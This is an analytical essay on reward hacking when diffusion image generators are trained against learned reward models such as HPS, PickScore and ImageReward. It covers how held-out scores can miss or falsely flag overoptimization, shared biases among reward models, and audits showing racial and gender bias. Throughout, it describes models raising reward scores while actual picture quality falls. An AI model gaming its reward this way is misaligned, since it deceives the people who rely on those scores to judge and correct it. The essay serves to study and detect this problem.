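The ranking of the other models depends on how ties are counted. ImageReward has the highest accuracy in the table when a tie earns half a point, but the detector and UnifiedReward do better when ties are excluded. Counting ties as failures would lower UnifiedReward to 0.43 and the detector to 0.23. In training, a tie does less harm than a wrong answer because it fails to penalize the flaw, whereas a wrong answer rewards it. In evaluation, a tie means the held-out score doesn't detect the flaw.

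In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the clean picture scored 0.227 on HPS and 0.60 on ORM, while the flawed one scored 0.290 and 1.0. Both scored 0.9 on the detector. None of the three scores would have alerted a researcher to the flaw. The ORM score isn't necessarily wrong, because ORM is meant to measure how well a picture matches the prompt, and the flawed picture may have had the better arrangement. The test measures sensitivity to visible flaws, which is only part of what a reward model should do.

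Hong and colleagues also built a score called ArtifactReward by using about 200 labeled pictures to refine the prompt for a vision-language model. It reached an accuracy of 0.80, although tuning it on clean and flawed pictures gave it an advantage over the other models. None of the four original rewards meaningfully raised this score during training.

### Better benchmark results from a generator judged to be hacking

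The results on WISE, a separate benchmark, make the diagnosis of reward hacking less certain. WISE uses GPT-4o to grade pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro's total from 0.2783 to 0.3587. All three component scores improved, including realism, which rose from 0.3550 to 0.4515. On a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, the total also rose, from 0.9114 to 0.9307.

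If WISE is a reasonable estimate of the true objective Hong and colleagues have in mind, the HPS-trained generator was better overall than its base model, despite its oversaturated colors and lower detector and ORM scores. In that case, training improved a weak generator while damaging some of its abilities. But GPT-4o may also score these pictures too highly, and the benchmark can't rule that out.

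HPS training had the opposite effect on the larger model, lowering its WISE total from 0.4685 to 0.4514. Realism fell from 0.5470 to 0.4745, while the aesthetic grade rose from 0.5528 to 0.6530. A better base model may have less to gain from an imperfect reward. But the decline in the total also depends on how its three parts are weighted. If they counted equally, the total would rise slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. The loss of realism is therefore stronger evidence of damage than the fall in the total.

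### When held-out scores fall

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report a much larger drop. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, whose checks rely on an object detector. The table compares training without a KL penalty, with one, and with their own method, GARDO. The run with the ordinary KL penalty also left out a normalization step, but removing that step alone made only a small difference.

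| Generator | GenEval (training reward) | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 28.2 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 28.4 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 28.7 | 5.15 | 22.5 | 0.97 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 29.4 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without the penalty, the generator improved at the task GenEval checks, but four of the five held-out scores, including those from several preference models, fell below the base model's. He and colleagues also describe noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds, so in this case the visible damage matches the drop in scores. Training on text rendering had a similar effect. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, while all five held-out scores fell and GenEval dropped from 0.63 to 0.52.

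GARDO reached the same GenEval score with much less damage, so a high GenEval score doesn't require bad pictures. It applies the KL penalty mainly to pictures whose training reward looks suspiciously high compared with their scores from other reward models. Those models are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, so neither is truly held out in the GARDO row. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence, and GARDO's scores on both were slightly below the base model's but well above those of the run without a penalty.

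The choice of method can matter as much when the training reward is a preference model. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several methods that send gradients through the reward model. On DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, ReFL raised HPS from 24.02 to 31.08, PickScore from 21.02 to 21.57 and ImageReward from −0.147 to 0.536. AlignProp raised HPS only to 25.12 and ImageReward to −0.033, and it lowered PickScore to 20.98. ReFL therefore gained far more on the training reward and also did better on both held-out scores.

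Kim and Sim describe the AlignProp result as mild reward hacking with falling auxiliary scores, but only PickScore fell, by 0.04. A drop that small is weak evidence of reward hacking, especially since ImageReward rose. The results also depend on the base model. When they used ReFL on Stable Diffusion 3, HPS rose from 28.77 to 29.45 and ImageReward barely rose, while PickScore fell from 22.45 to 22.38.

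They think some methods raise the reward through tiny changes to the picture that have little to do with its quality. They measure a reward model's "sharpness" as the drop in its score after a small change chosen to lower the score as much as possible. During one training run, greater sharpness went with lower PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). Many things change together during training, so the correlations don't show the cause. Training AlignProp against a smoothed version of the reward gives more convincing evidence, because it raised all three scores, with HPS reaching 29.59 and PickScore 21.51.

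Adding a second training reward can also limit the fall in other scores. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) combines GenEval with HPS and reports richer scenes that still contain the requested objects. Reward hacking starts later and is less severe, but it can still dominate if training lasts long enough. Hong and colleagues likewise found that combining HPS with the detector helped only partly.

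### When related scores rise together

CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was the exception in the GenEval run without a penalty. It rose slightly while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73, so a researcher who had held out only CLIPScore would have missed the decline.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports that CLIPScore rose after training on GenEval, and treats this as evidence that the improvement did not come from reward hacking. PickScore fell modestly late in training, which the paper attributes to GenEval favoring simple, unambiguous pictures that its detector recognizes easily. That explanation is plausible, but a generator could also raise its GenEval score by making such pictures while everything else got worse. The rise in CLIPScore supports the narrower claim that the pictures still matched their prompts, and the small fall in PickScore makes a total collapse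 unlikely.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues found a similar split after training on CLIP. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.27 percent and ICT, another score for prompt matching, by 6.16 percent. HPS had fallen by 2.78 percent, and HP, a second human preference score, by 4.38 percent. ICT's rise shows that the gain was not limited to a quirk of CLIP, but it is not evidence of better visual quality.

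Two scores that rise together in one run may still separate at another checkpoint or on other prompts. When Ba and colleagues tested the best checkpoint of their CLIP-trained generator on a different prompt set, PartiPrompts, average HPS rose from 0.2856 to 0.2915 but ICT fell from 0.8965 to 0.8958.

### When every score rises

In the GenEval table above, all five held-out scores rose in the run with the ordinary KL penalty. That run also raised the training reward less, to 0.81 instead of 0.95. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), PickScore was the held-out "golden metric", and it rose with the training reward at first, then stalled or declined. A rise in all the held-out scores may therefore mean only that the researchers stopped training early enough.

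*RewardSDS* (Chachy, Yariv and Benaim, 2025) compares three rewards in the same setting. Its method optimizes one picture at a time, using a frozen diffusion model as a guide. At each step, it tries several random noise samples and gives more weight to those that lead to a higher reward. The comparison covers 25 prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also grades each picture from 1 to 10.

| Score | No reward | Optimizing CLIP | Optimizing the aesthetic score | Optimizing ImageReward |
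|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.93 | 28.96 | 27.30 | 28.84 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.42 | 5.49 | 5.67 | 5.54 |
| ImageReward | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| Gemini grade | 6.74 | 6.92 | 6.83 | 7.19 |

Each score was highest when it was the one being optimized. Optimizing one reward also improved the others, as Chachy and colleagues conclude, except that optimizing the aesthetic score lowered the CLIP score.

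The two scores use different units, so we divide each gain by the gain from optimizing that score directly. Optimizing ImageReward produced a CLIP gain of 0.91, which is 88 percent of the 1.03 gain from optimizing CLIP. Optimizing CLIP produced an ImageReward gain of 0.19, which is only 31 percent of the 0.62 gain from optimizing ImageReward. Training on ImageReward and holding out CLIP therefore gives a more favorable result than the reverse.

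All four scores rose when ImageReward was the optimized reward, and human ratings rose too. Fifty participants rated pictures for 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. For the half of the prompts taken from the MS-COCO image collection, the average rating for how well the pictures matched the prompt rose from 2.85 to 3.93, and the average rating for realism rose from 2.66 to 3.18. Both ratings also rose for the other half. The human ratings are needed because every score could also rise if all the reward models overvalued the same feature.

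### Do the scores agree about individual pictures?

An average can rise even if most pictures get worse, if a few improve enough. Ba and colleagues therefore counted how many pictures scored higher than the base model's on all four of their measures (CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP). After HPS training, 88.3 percent of the pictures had a higher HPS, but only 8.0 percent were higher on all four, and 3.1 percent were lower on all four. If the four scores had moved independently, about 6.8 percent would have improved on all of them, so the scores rose together only slightly more often than expected by chance.

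Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, made a similar count under much lighter optimization. They trained a small network to predict a picture's HPSv2 score from its prompt and starting noise. For each prompt, the network ranked 100 noises, and the generator SDXL made a picture only from the best one. They compared this picture with one from an unselected noise, for 100 prompts. With the best of their three predictors, the selected picture improved on:

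| Scores that had to improve | Prompts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 58 |
| HPSv3 | 61 |
| PickScore | 56 |
| ImageReward | 43 |
| HPSv2 and PickScore | 41 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 30 |
| HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore | 34 |
| All four | 16 |

The other two predictors improved all four scores on 14 and 12 prompts. We calculated from the full set of counts that the best predictor improved no score on 13 prompts and that the scores disagreed on the remaining 71. In the most common disagreement, on 18 prompts, every score rose except ImageReward.

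The choice of held-out score therefore matters here too. Of the 58 prompts on which HPSv2 improved, PickScore also improved on 41 and ImageReward on 30. Still, all four scores improved on 16 prompts, compared with the 8 or 9 or so expected if the scores were independent.

Choosing a noise this way barely changes the scores, so these counts don't measure overoptimization. Chance could produce both an improvement on 58 prompts out of 100 and ImageReward's 43. The counts are more useful for showing how often the scores disagree about ordinary pictures.

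For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", for example, two of the predictors led to pictures with four dogs, and both pictures scored higher than the unselected one on HPSv2 and HPSv3. But ImageReward ranked one of the four-dog pictures last, and PickScore gave its highest score to a picture with three dogs.

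## How much do the common image reward models have in common?

Two reward models can disagree about an image and still overvalue the same style. A rise in the held-out score would then be misleading. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of preference training for diffusion models, Yan and Cheng (2026) warn that automated evaluators may rest on the same assumptions as the training objective. How far this warning applies depends on the models, so it helps to know how developers built them.

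### How developers built the reward models

Developers build an image reward model by training a pretrained network, the backbone, to predict human judgments of pictures. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak et al., 2023) fine-tuned CLIP on users' choices to make PickScore, and *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao et al., 2023) fine-tuned CLIP on the choices of hired annotators. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) used a vision-language model instead, and *HPSv3++* (2026) extends that work. The largest set of labels belongs to Arena, a company that ranks image generators by visitors' votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of those votes.

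In the table, DiffusionDB is a large collection of prompts written by users and the pictures generated from them. COCO is a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

| Reward model | Backbone | Prompts | Pictures | Labels | Who labeled, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP-L | Not used | Photographs and early generated pictures | Over 400,000 | People rated single pictures |
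| ImageReward | BLIP | DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion | 137,000 | Hired annotators compared pictures for one prompt |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Users of a web application | Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL variants and a relative of 1.5 | 584,000 | Users chose between two pictures for their own prompt, or declared a tie |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT, and COCO captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, COCO photographs; five more generators for testing | 798,000 | Contractors ranked pictures by looks and match to the prompt |
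| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | HPSv2's prompts, captions of photographs, Midjourney users' prompts | 16 generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and photographs | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair judged looks, match and coherence; Midjourney users' own picks |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | Captions of photographs, captions by Gemini, prompts that ask for written text | Qwen-Image | 212,000 new | Annotators chose the best and worst of six, once for match and once for looks |
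| Arena's model | Qwen3.6-27B | Visitors to Arena | More than 100 generators | About 5 million | Visitors voted between two pictures |

UnifiedReward is also a vision-language model. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes UnifiedReward's second version as a judge that gives one score meant to cover both how good an image looks and how well it matches the prompt.

The label counts are less comparable than they seem. In HPSv2's training set, one annotator ranked four pictures for each prompt, and each ranking counts as six comparisons, so the 645,090 training comparisons come from only 107,515 rankings. Wu and colleagues point out that 34.9 percent of the examples in PickScore's data come from prompts that occur more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues limited the effect by giving frequent prompts less weight.

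The labelers also differed in what they knew and how they were screened. PickScore's users judged images made from their own prompts, so they knew what picture they had wanted. HPSv2's contractors judged other people's prompts and had no special training in art. HPSv3's annotators first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the PickScore users' choices, they scored 68.0 percent, against 56.8 percent for random guessing (a tie could earn half a point). These differences should make the reward models' errors less alike, since each group of labelers has its own tastes and gaps in knowledge.

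### Where the models overlap

PickScore and HPSv2 are very similar. Both start from CLIP ViT-H/14, use the same training formula, and train for 4,000 steps with 128 examples per step, at nearly the same learning rate (0.000003 and 0.0000033). They differ mainly in their data, and Wu and colleagues adjusted only the later layers of the network for HPSv2. Before any preference training, CLIP ViT-H/14 picks the human favorite in 65.1 percent of HPSv2's test pairs, so both models probably inherit some of their good and bad judgment from it. Zhang and colleagues used this pair in both directions when they introduced cross-reward evaluation.

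All of ImageReward's training prompts and about three quarters of HPSv2's come from DiffusionDB. Many of these prompts contain style words, with 28.5 percent mentioning "artstation", a website for digital art, and 15.0 percent naming the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such words, which should reduce the overlap in style but not in subject matter. HPSv3 reuses HPSv2's prompts, so DiffusionDB influences that model too.

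Pictures from old Stable Diffusion models make up all of ImageReward's data, about half of HPSv2's, and, if closely related models are included, all of PickScore's. None of these three reward models learned from pictures by the strongest current generators, so they have to extrapolate when they score such pictures. On HPSv3's test set, which includes newer generators and good photographs, PickScore and HPSv2 reach 65.6 and 65.3 percent accuracy, compared with 79.8 and 83.3 percent on HPSv2's test set. Some of that drop may be because the pairs in HPSv3's test set are harder.

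Some overlaps are harder to see because one reward model was used to build another's data. To find photographs for HPSv3, Ma and colleagues scored a large collection with the LAION aesthetic predictor and kept the top 10 percent in each category. These 57,759 photographs were meant to represent the upper end of quality, so the predictor's scores helped define what "good" meant for HPSv3.

HPSv3++ is even closer to its predecessor. It starts from a version of HPSv3 moved to a newer backbone. After people labeled the new pictures, its developers discarded any label that both HPSv3 and a Qwen judge disagreed with. This filter and other cleaning reduced the labels from about 309,000 to 212,000. The filter surely removed some careless answers, but it may also have removed labels that would have corrected HPSv3 where the Qwen judge made the same error.

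The three newest models in the table all use Alibaba's Qwen family. Ban, Hsu and colleagues use Qwen3.6-27B both for Arena's reward model and for the judge meant to catch reward hacking. Future evaluations may therefore be affected less by CLIP's weaknesses and more by Qwen's.

### What a shared bias does to the held-out score

Shared ingredients don't prove shared errors. A small model shows how much such errors would matter, though it is only an illustration and its numbers don't describe any real reward model. Suppose the scores of each picture are:

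training reward = g + b + e₁

held-out reward = g + b + e₂

Here g is the picture's true quality and b is a bias that both reward models share, such as a tendency to score bright colors higher. The terms e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each model. All four terms are independent and normally distributed, with variance Vg for g, Vb for b, and Ve for each of e₁ and e₂.

Now a developer selects pictures with a high training reward, which raises its average by D. The selection uses only the sum, so each part of the sum rises in proportion to its variance:

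rise in true quality = D × Vg / (Vg + Vb + Ve)

rise in shared bias = D × Vb / (Vg + Vb + Ve)

The held-out reward contains both of these parts. Its own quirk e₂ stays the same on average, because the selection has nothing to do with it. Therefore:

rise in held-out reward = D × (Vg + Vb) / (Vg + Vb + Ve)

With all variances equal to 1, picking the best of about 15 pictures by training reward would raise that reward by 3, the held-out reward by 2, and true quality by 1. The held-out reward is useful because it excludes the part of the gain that came from e₁, but half of the held-out gain is still bias.

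In general, the biased share of the held-out gain is Vb / (Vg + Vb). If the shared bias has a quarter of the variance of true quality, the share is 20 percent. Ve does not appear in this formula, so making the reward models less noisy won't reduce the share. Averaging ten held-out rewards that contain the same b won't reduce it either, because their quirks cancel out but the average still rises by 2 when true quality rises by 1.

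We can't detect the problem from the correlation between two reward models. The correlation is 2/3 in the example, but it would also be 2/3 if Vg were 2 and Vb were 0, in which case the held-out gain would be entirely real. Kim and Mills's counts of how often four scores improved together have the same limitation. The scores could agree because they all reward quality or because they all reward the same irrelevant feature, and we need human labels to distinguish the two.

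### Strong optimization breaks the model

In this model, as with purely independent noise, true quality can rise slowly but never fall, so the model can't describe severe overoptimization. It is reasonable for selection among ordinary pictures, such as best-of-N with a modest N, but training changes which pictures the generator makes, and the variances measured on the old pictures may not hold for the new ones.

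Quality and bias may also stop being independent. A little more color can improve a dull picture and much more makes it worse, but a reward model that gives higher scores for color may keep raising the score. To represent this, let Vg be 1, Vb be 4 and Ve be 1, and give g and b a covariance of −1.5, so that pictures with more of the bias tend to be worse. The variance of the training reward is then 1 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 3. If the training reward rises by 3, the held-out reward rises by 2, as before, but true quality falls by 0.5.

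A researcher who sees only the two scores can't distinguish this case from the earlier one. Even the revised formulas assume normal distributions and selection from a fixed set of pictures, so they fail once training produces kinds of pictures that the base model would almost never make. No variance measured beforehand predicts how the scores will change after that.

### A held-out score can also fall for no good reason

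The opposite error occurs when training changes something that only the held-out reward model penalizes. For example, scenes became simpler during detector training, which may have lowered HPS without making the pictures worse.

Suppose there is no shared bias, Vg is 1, each quirk has a variance of 4, and the two quirks have a covariance of −2, so one model tends to undervalue what the other overvalues. If the training reward rises by 5, true quality rises by 1 and the held-out reward falls by 1. A researcher would report overoptimization even though the pictures had improved.

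An experiment in *HPSv3++* may contain both kinds of error. The paper trained FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps on HPSv3 and, in a separate run, on HPSv3++.

| Held-out measure | Before training | Trained on HPSv3 | Trained on HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.329 | 0.327 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.00 | 6.51 | 6.41 |
| CLIPScore | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| GenEval | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.903 |

In the HPSv3 run on FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score rose at every checkpoint. Both are related to the training reward, since HPSv3 reused HPSv2's prompts and used the aesthetic predictor to choose its photographs. GenEval, which uses no preference labels, peaked at 0.893 after 200 steps and ended below its starting value. A researcher who had held out only HPSv2 and the aesthetic score would have missed this decline. GenEval doesn't test attractiveness, so the pictures may still have become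 more attractive. When the developers trained Qwen-Image on HPSv3, GenEval rose from 0.947 to 0.970, so the decline on FLUX.1-dev is not a general result.

The reverse happened in the HPSv3++ run. CLIPScore fell by 9 percent, which suggests that the pictures matched their prompts less well, while GenEval rose. I would trust GenEval more for positions and counts, because CLIP is weak at both. But both measures could be right if the generator got better at simple lists of objects and worse at other requests. The experiment has no human ratings of prompt matching at these checkpoints, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

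### Do newer backbones and newer data help?

A better backbone can detect things that CLIP and BLIP miss. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a reward model one picture with a correct and an incorrect description. Since the picture stays the same, its attractiveness can't affect the choice. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on three of the paper's tests, where guessing would give 50%.

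| Reward model | Positions of objects (WhatsUp) | Spatial relations (CV-Bench) | Same words, different arrangement (Winoground) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.9 | 53.5 | 55.4 |
| ImageReward | 52.0 | 51.8 | 56.8 |
| PickScore | 50.6 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| HPSv2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 54.2 |
| HPSv3 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 66.9 |

If a generator trained on PickScore starts putting objects in the wrong place, neither HPSv2 nor ImageReward is likely to detect the error, but HPSv3 has a much better chance. The older models all leave out the same part of g. This differs from the shared bias b, because the models don't actively reward misplaced objects, but the effect on a held-out evaluation is similar, since the damage doesn't show up in the scores.

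Ma and colleagues trained reward models with different backbones on the same data. On HPSv3's test set, the CLIP version judged 63.5 percent of pairs correctly and the Qwen2-VL-7B version 76.9 percent, so the two must disagree on at least 13.4 percent of pairs. On HPSv2's older test set, the gap was only about 3 points. A smaller Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters, got 66.3 percent on the newer set and did slightly worse than CLIP on the older one, so the backbone's size seems to matter as well as its type.

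However, preference training can undo part of the advantage. Su and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ImageReward's data and found that it became worse at visual reasoning as it learned to predict preferences. Changing fewer of its weights helped only a little, and averaging its weights with the original model's didn't help. Another method trained the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a picture was good. This preserved most of the visual reasoning, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower.

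Su and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the two pictures in an ordinary preference pair usually differ in style, flaws and correctness all at once, so a model can predict many choices from looks alone. The LAION aesthetic predictor gives some support to this idea. It never receives the prompt, yet it picks the human favorite in 76.8 percent of HPSv2's test pairs, more than ImageReward's 74.0 percent. If the labels allow this shortcut, reward models with very different backbones may all learn it. Su and colleagues therefore added training pairs in which the picture stays the same and the description changes. The resulting reward model did better on visual reasoning without losing preference accuracy.

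Ban, Xie and colleagues offer more direct evidence that different backbones are not enough to make reward models' errors independent. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward 2.0. These models cover CLIP, BLIP and vision-language backbones, so if their errors were independent, they should partly cancel out. But in comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 prompts, the trained generator beat its base model only 38.2 percent of the time. With FLUX.1-dev as the base, the trained generator won 51.0 percent of the time.

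Ban, Xie and colleagues attribute the result to an aesthetic bias that all four rewards share. That is plausible, but the combination may also have done badly because it included two poor training rewards, whether or not their errors were the same. Training on HPSv3 alone gave a win rate of 32.9 percent and ImageReward alone 32.8, compared with 52.2 for PickScore alone. Gemini could also be biased. Human votes also suggest, though only indirectly, that the combined generator is worse than the base model, since a generator trained with a fifth reward scheme beat the combined one in 70.2 percent of comparisons and the base model in 55.9 percent.

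Newer data should reduce mistakes that come from old pictures. Arena's votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators, so the peculiarities of early Stable Diffusion have much less influence. Ban, Hsu and colleagues also slightly varied the brightness, contrast and color of the training pictures and added noise, so that the reward model would depend less on such details. But Arena's visitors still choose between whole pictures, so their votes mix looks with prompt matching, as the older data did. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, quality soon leveled off and then declined.

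The labels for HPSv3++ differ more from the older ones, because annotators judged prompt matching and looks separately. Both pictures in each pair also come from the same generator, as do the pictures compared during reward training, so the reward model can't do well just by recognizing which generator is better.

### HPSv3++ and pictures changed by reinforcement learning

Most reward models learn from pictures that nobody has optimized, but developers then use them to score pictures that change as the generator trains. *HPSv3++* tries to address this. After learning from the new human labels, the model trains on unlabeled pictures from several generators and from six checkpoints of reinforcement-learning runs. It also receives a number indicating how far the generator's training has gone.

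The motivation was that HPSv3's scores for pictures generated from the same prompt became less spread out as reinforcement learning progressed. Their standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82, whereas with HPSv3++ it rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The paper interprets the increase as a better ability to tell good pictures from bad ones late in training.

I don't think the spread is good evidence for that. The pictures become more alike during training, as the paper acknowledges, so an accurate reward model might well give them more similar scores. The larger spread of HPSv3++ also comes partly from its training objective, which rewards spread and requires more of it at later stages. When the developers kept the pictures fixed and changed only the number for training progress, the spread still increased in 98.3 percent of the groups. For SDXL, it went from 1.24 to 1.60.

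Human judgments provide better support. On 100 prompts, twelve annotators preferred Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3++ to Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3 in 77.5 percent of comparisons. HPSv3++ also reached 86.7 percent accuracy on HPSv3's test set, compared with 76.9 percent for HPSv3. HPSv3++ therefore appears to be a better training reward, although the paper reports that aggressive settings made both models more prone to reward hacking.

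Neither result shows that HPSv3++ would be a good held-out reward. The accuracy test doesn't measure how well it judges pictures optimized against another model, and the human study tests image generators trained on HPSv3++ itself. It would be an especially poor check on HPSv3, from which it inherits weights, data and a label filter. An evaluator would also have to choose a value for its training-progress input, which can change the score of the same picture.

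### How could we measure independence?

Here, two reward models count as independent if, given the true quality of the pictures, knowing one model's error doesn't help predict the other's. Their scores can still be strongly correlated, because two accurate models will both follow quality.

The simplest test uses pairs of pictures for which people have chosen the better one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of pairs that each reward model gets wrong, and p₁₂ the share that both get wrong. Then:

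error correlation = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

An error correlation of 0 means that two models make joint errors as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pairs. The published accuracies of PickScore and HPSv2 are compatible with any error correlation between −0.23 and 0.89. PickScore gets 20.2 percent of HPSv2's test pairs wrong, and HPSv2 gets 16.7 percent wrong. Independent errors would coincide on about 3.4 percent of pairs, but the real overlap could be anything from 0 to 16.7 percent.

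Disagreement among annotators can inflate the error correlation between reward models. On HPSv2's test set, a single annotator matched the averaged ranking 85.0 percent of the time. If two reward models always chose the majority's favorite and we checked them against one annotator, both would appear wrong on the same 15 percent of pairs, giving an error correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

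Each pair therefore needs several annotators. Researchers can then define a reward model's error as its predicted probability that people choose a picture minus the share who chose it. They could split the annotators into two random groups and compute each model's error from a different group, which keeps chance variation among annotators out of the correlation between the two models' errors. Any bias that all the annotators share would remain, but that is a problem with the gold standard.

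The test also has to include optimized pictures. Two models may make unrelated errors on ordinary pictures and then both overrate the style that training discovers. Researchers could take checkpoints at several levels of training reward, pair each picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt and seed, and ask people which is better. Two rates would be useful:

- **Detection rate:** when the training reward favors the optimized picture but people favor the base picture, how often does the held-out reward agree with people?
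- **False-alarm rate:** when people and the training reward both favor the optimized picture, how often does the held-out reward favor the base picture?

Suppose the training reward favors the optimized picture in 400 pairs, and people prefer the base picture in 150 of them. If the held-out reward agrees with people in 30 of those 150, its detection rate is 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If it favors the base picture in 25 of the other 250 pairs, its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. A rise in the held-out score would then be weak evidence that the pictures had improved.

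The same rates on ordinary pairs provide a baseline. If a held-out reward corrects 60 percent of the training reward's errors before optimization and only 20 percent afterwards, the two models' errors are less independent on the optimized images, which are the ones that matter here.

Researchers would need to repeat the test with the two rewards swapped, because one model may detect the other's errors but not vice versa. They would also need to repeat it for different training methods. A pair of rewards could pass with best-of-N but fail when training sends gradients through the reward model, since gradients can lead to pictures that the base model would almost never produce.

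## Which mistakes do image reward models make together?

Researchers have found several faults in generated pictures that more than one reward model fails to penalize or even rewards. The evidence comes from optimizing a reward and examining the resulting pictures, and from scoring pictures that differ in a known way. The reward models share only some of their mistakes, so a held-out reward may reveal one fault but miss another.

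### Who appears in the picture

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited common reward models for racial and gender bias. They tested three one-step generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) with ReNO, which adjusts a picture's starting noise to raise its score. The rewards included PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor.

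The test for sexualized content used prompts for full-body photos of men and women doing ordinary things, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. A classifier labeled pictures generated before and after optimization as neutral or unsafe for work. Optimizing PickScore raised the share of unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The share of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects. PickScore had the largest effect overall, but ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor produced a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo.

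The test for race was harder to set up because it needed pictures of people of different races from prompts that didn't mention race. Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noises that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that asked only for a doctor. They did this for 15 occupations and then optimized each noise for 100 steps. They classified the person in each picture by measuring the picture's similarity to photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender.

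| Reward optimized | Non-White subjects classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

With HPSv2 and ImageReward, more than 80 percent of the pictures of Black subjects turned into pictures classified as White, while pictures of White subjects almost always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39 percent of female subjects into male ones, and CLIP did the same to more than 26 percent.

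The generators could cause some of this. They tend to produce little racial diversity when a prompt doesn't specify race, so noise that yields a Black doctor is unusual, and almost any change to it might bring back the generator's default. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also optimized the noise to lower the score. Non-White subjects then mostly kept their classification, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward more of the other subjects became Black. This is good evidence that the rewards determine the direction of the change. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classifier relies on CLIP and ReNO gives each reward a different weight.

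The researchers also scored existing sets of matched pictures that differ mainly in race or gender, though details such as earrings or background sometimes differ too. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest on average, even when the prompt described someone as "dishonest". PickScore, CLIP and VQAScore showed smaller differences. CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last, while VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for flattering descriptions but much lower for unflattering ones.

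The models agreed more on gender. They tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men hold and women higher for jobs that mostly women hold, in line with US employment statistics. The only exceptions were many jobs held mostly by women, for which the models still scored men higher.

HPSv2 and ImageReward share the bias toward White subjects despite their different backbones. Their overlapping training data may be part of the reason, but the audit did not retrain the reward models on other data, so it can't separate the effect of the training data from other causes.

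### A typical picture or a correct one?

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether a picture can score well by looking typical despite being wrong. One prompt describes an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong picture shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

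The full benchmark contains 45,400 such pairs, covering animals, objects and people. For people, "typical" means the picture follows a social stereotype, such as a link between wealth and a privileged group. Two vision-language models checked that every picture matched the description used to generate it. The correct and wrong pictures barely differed on standard measures of image quality.

Six annotators judged 900 of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of these pairs for which each judge chose the correct picture.

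| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91 | 82 | 86 |
| HPSv2 | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| PickScore | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 32 | 28 |
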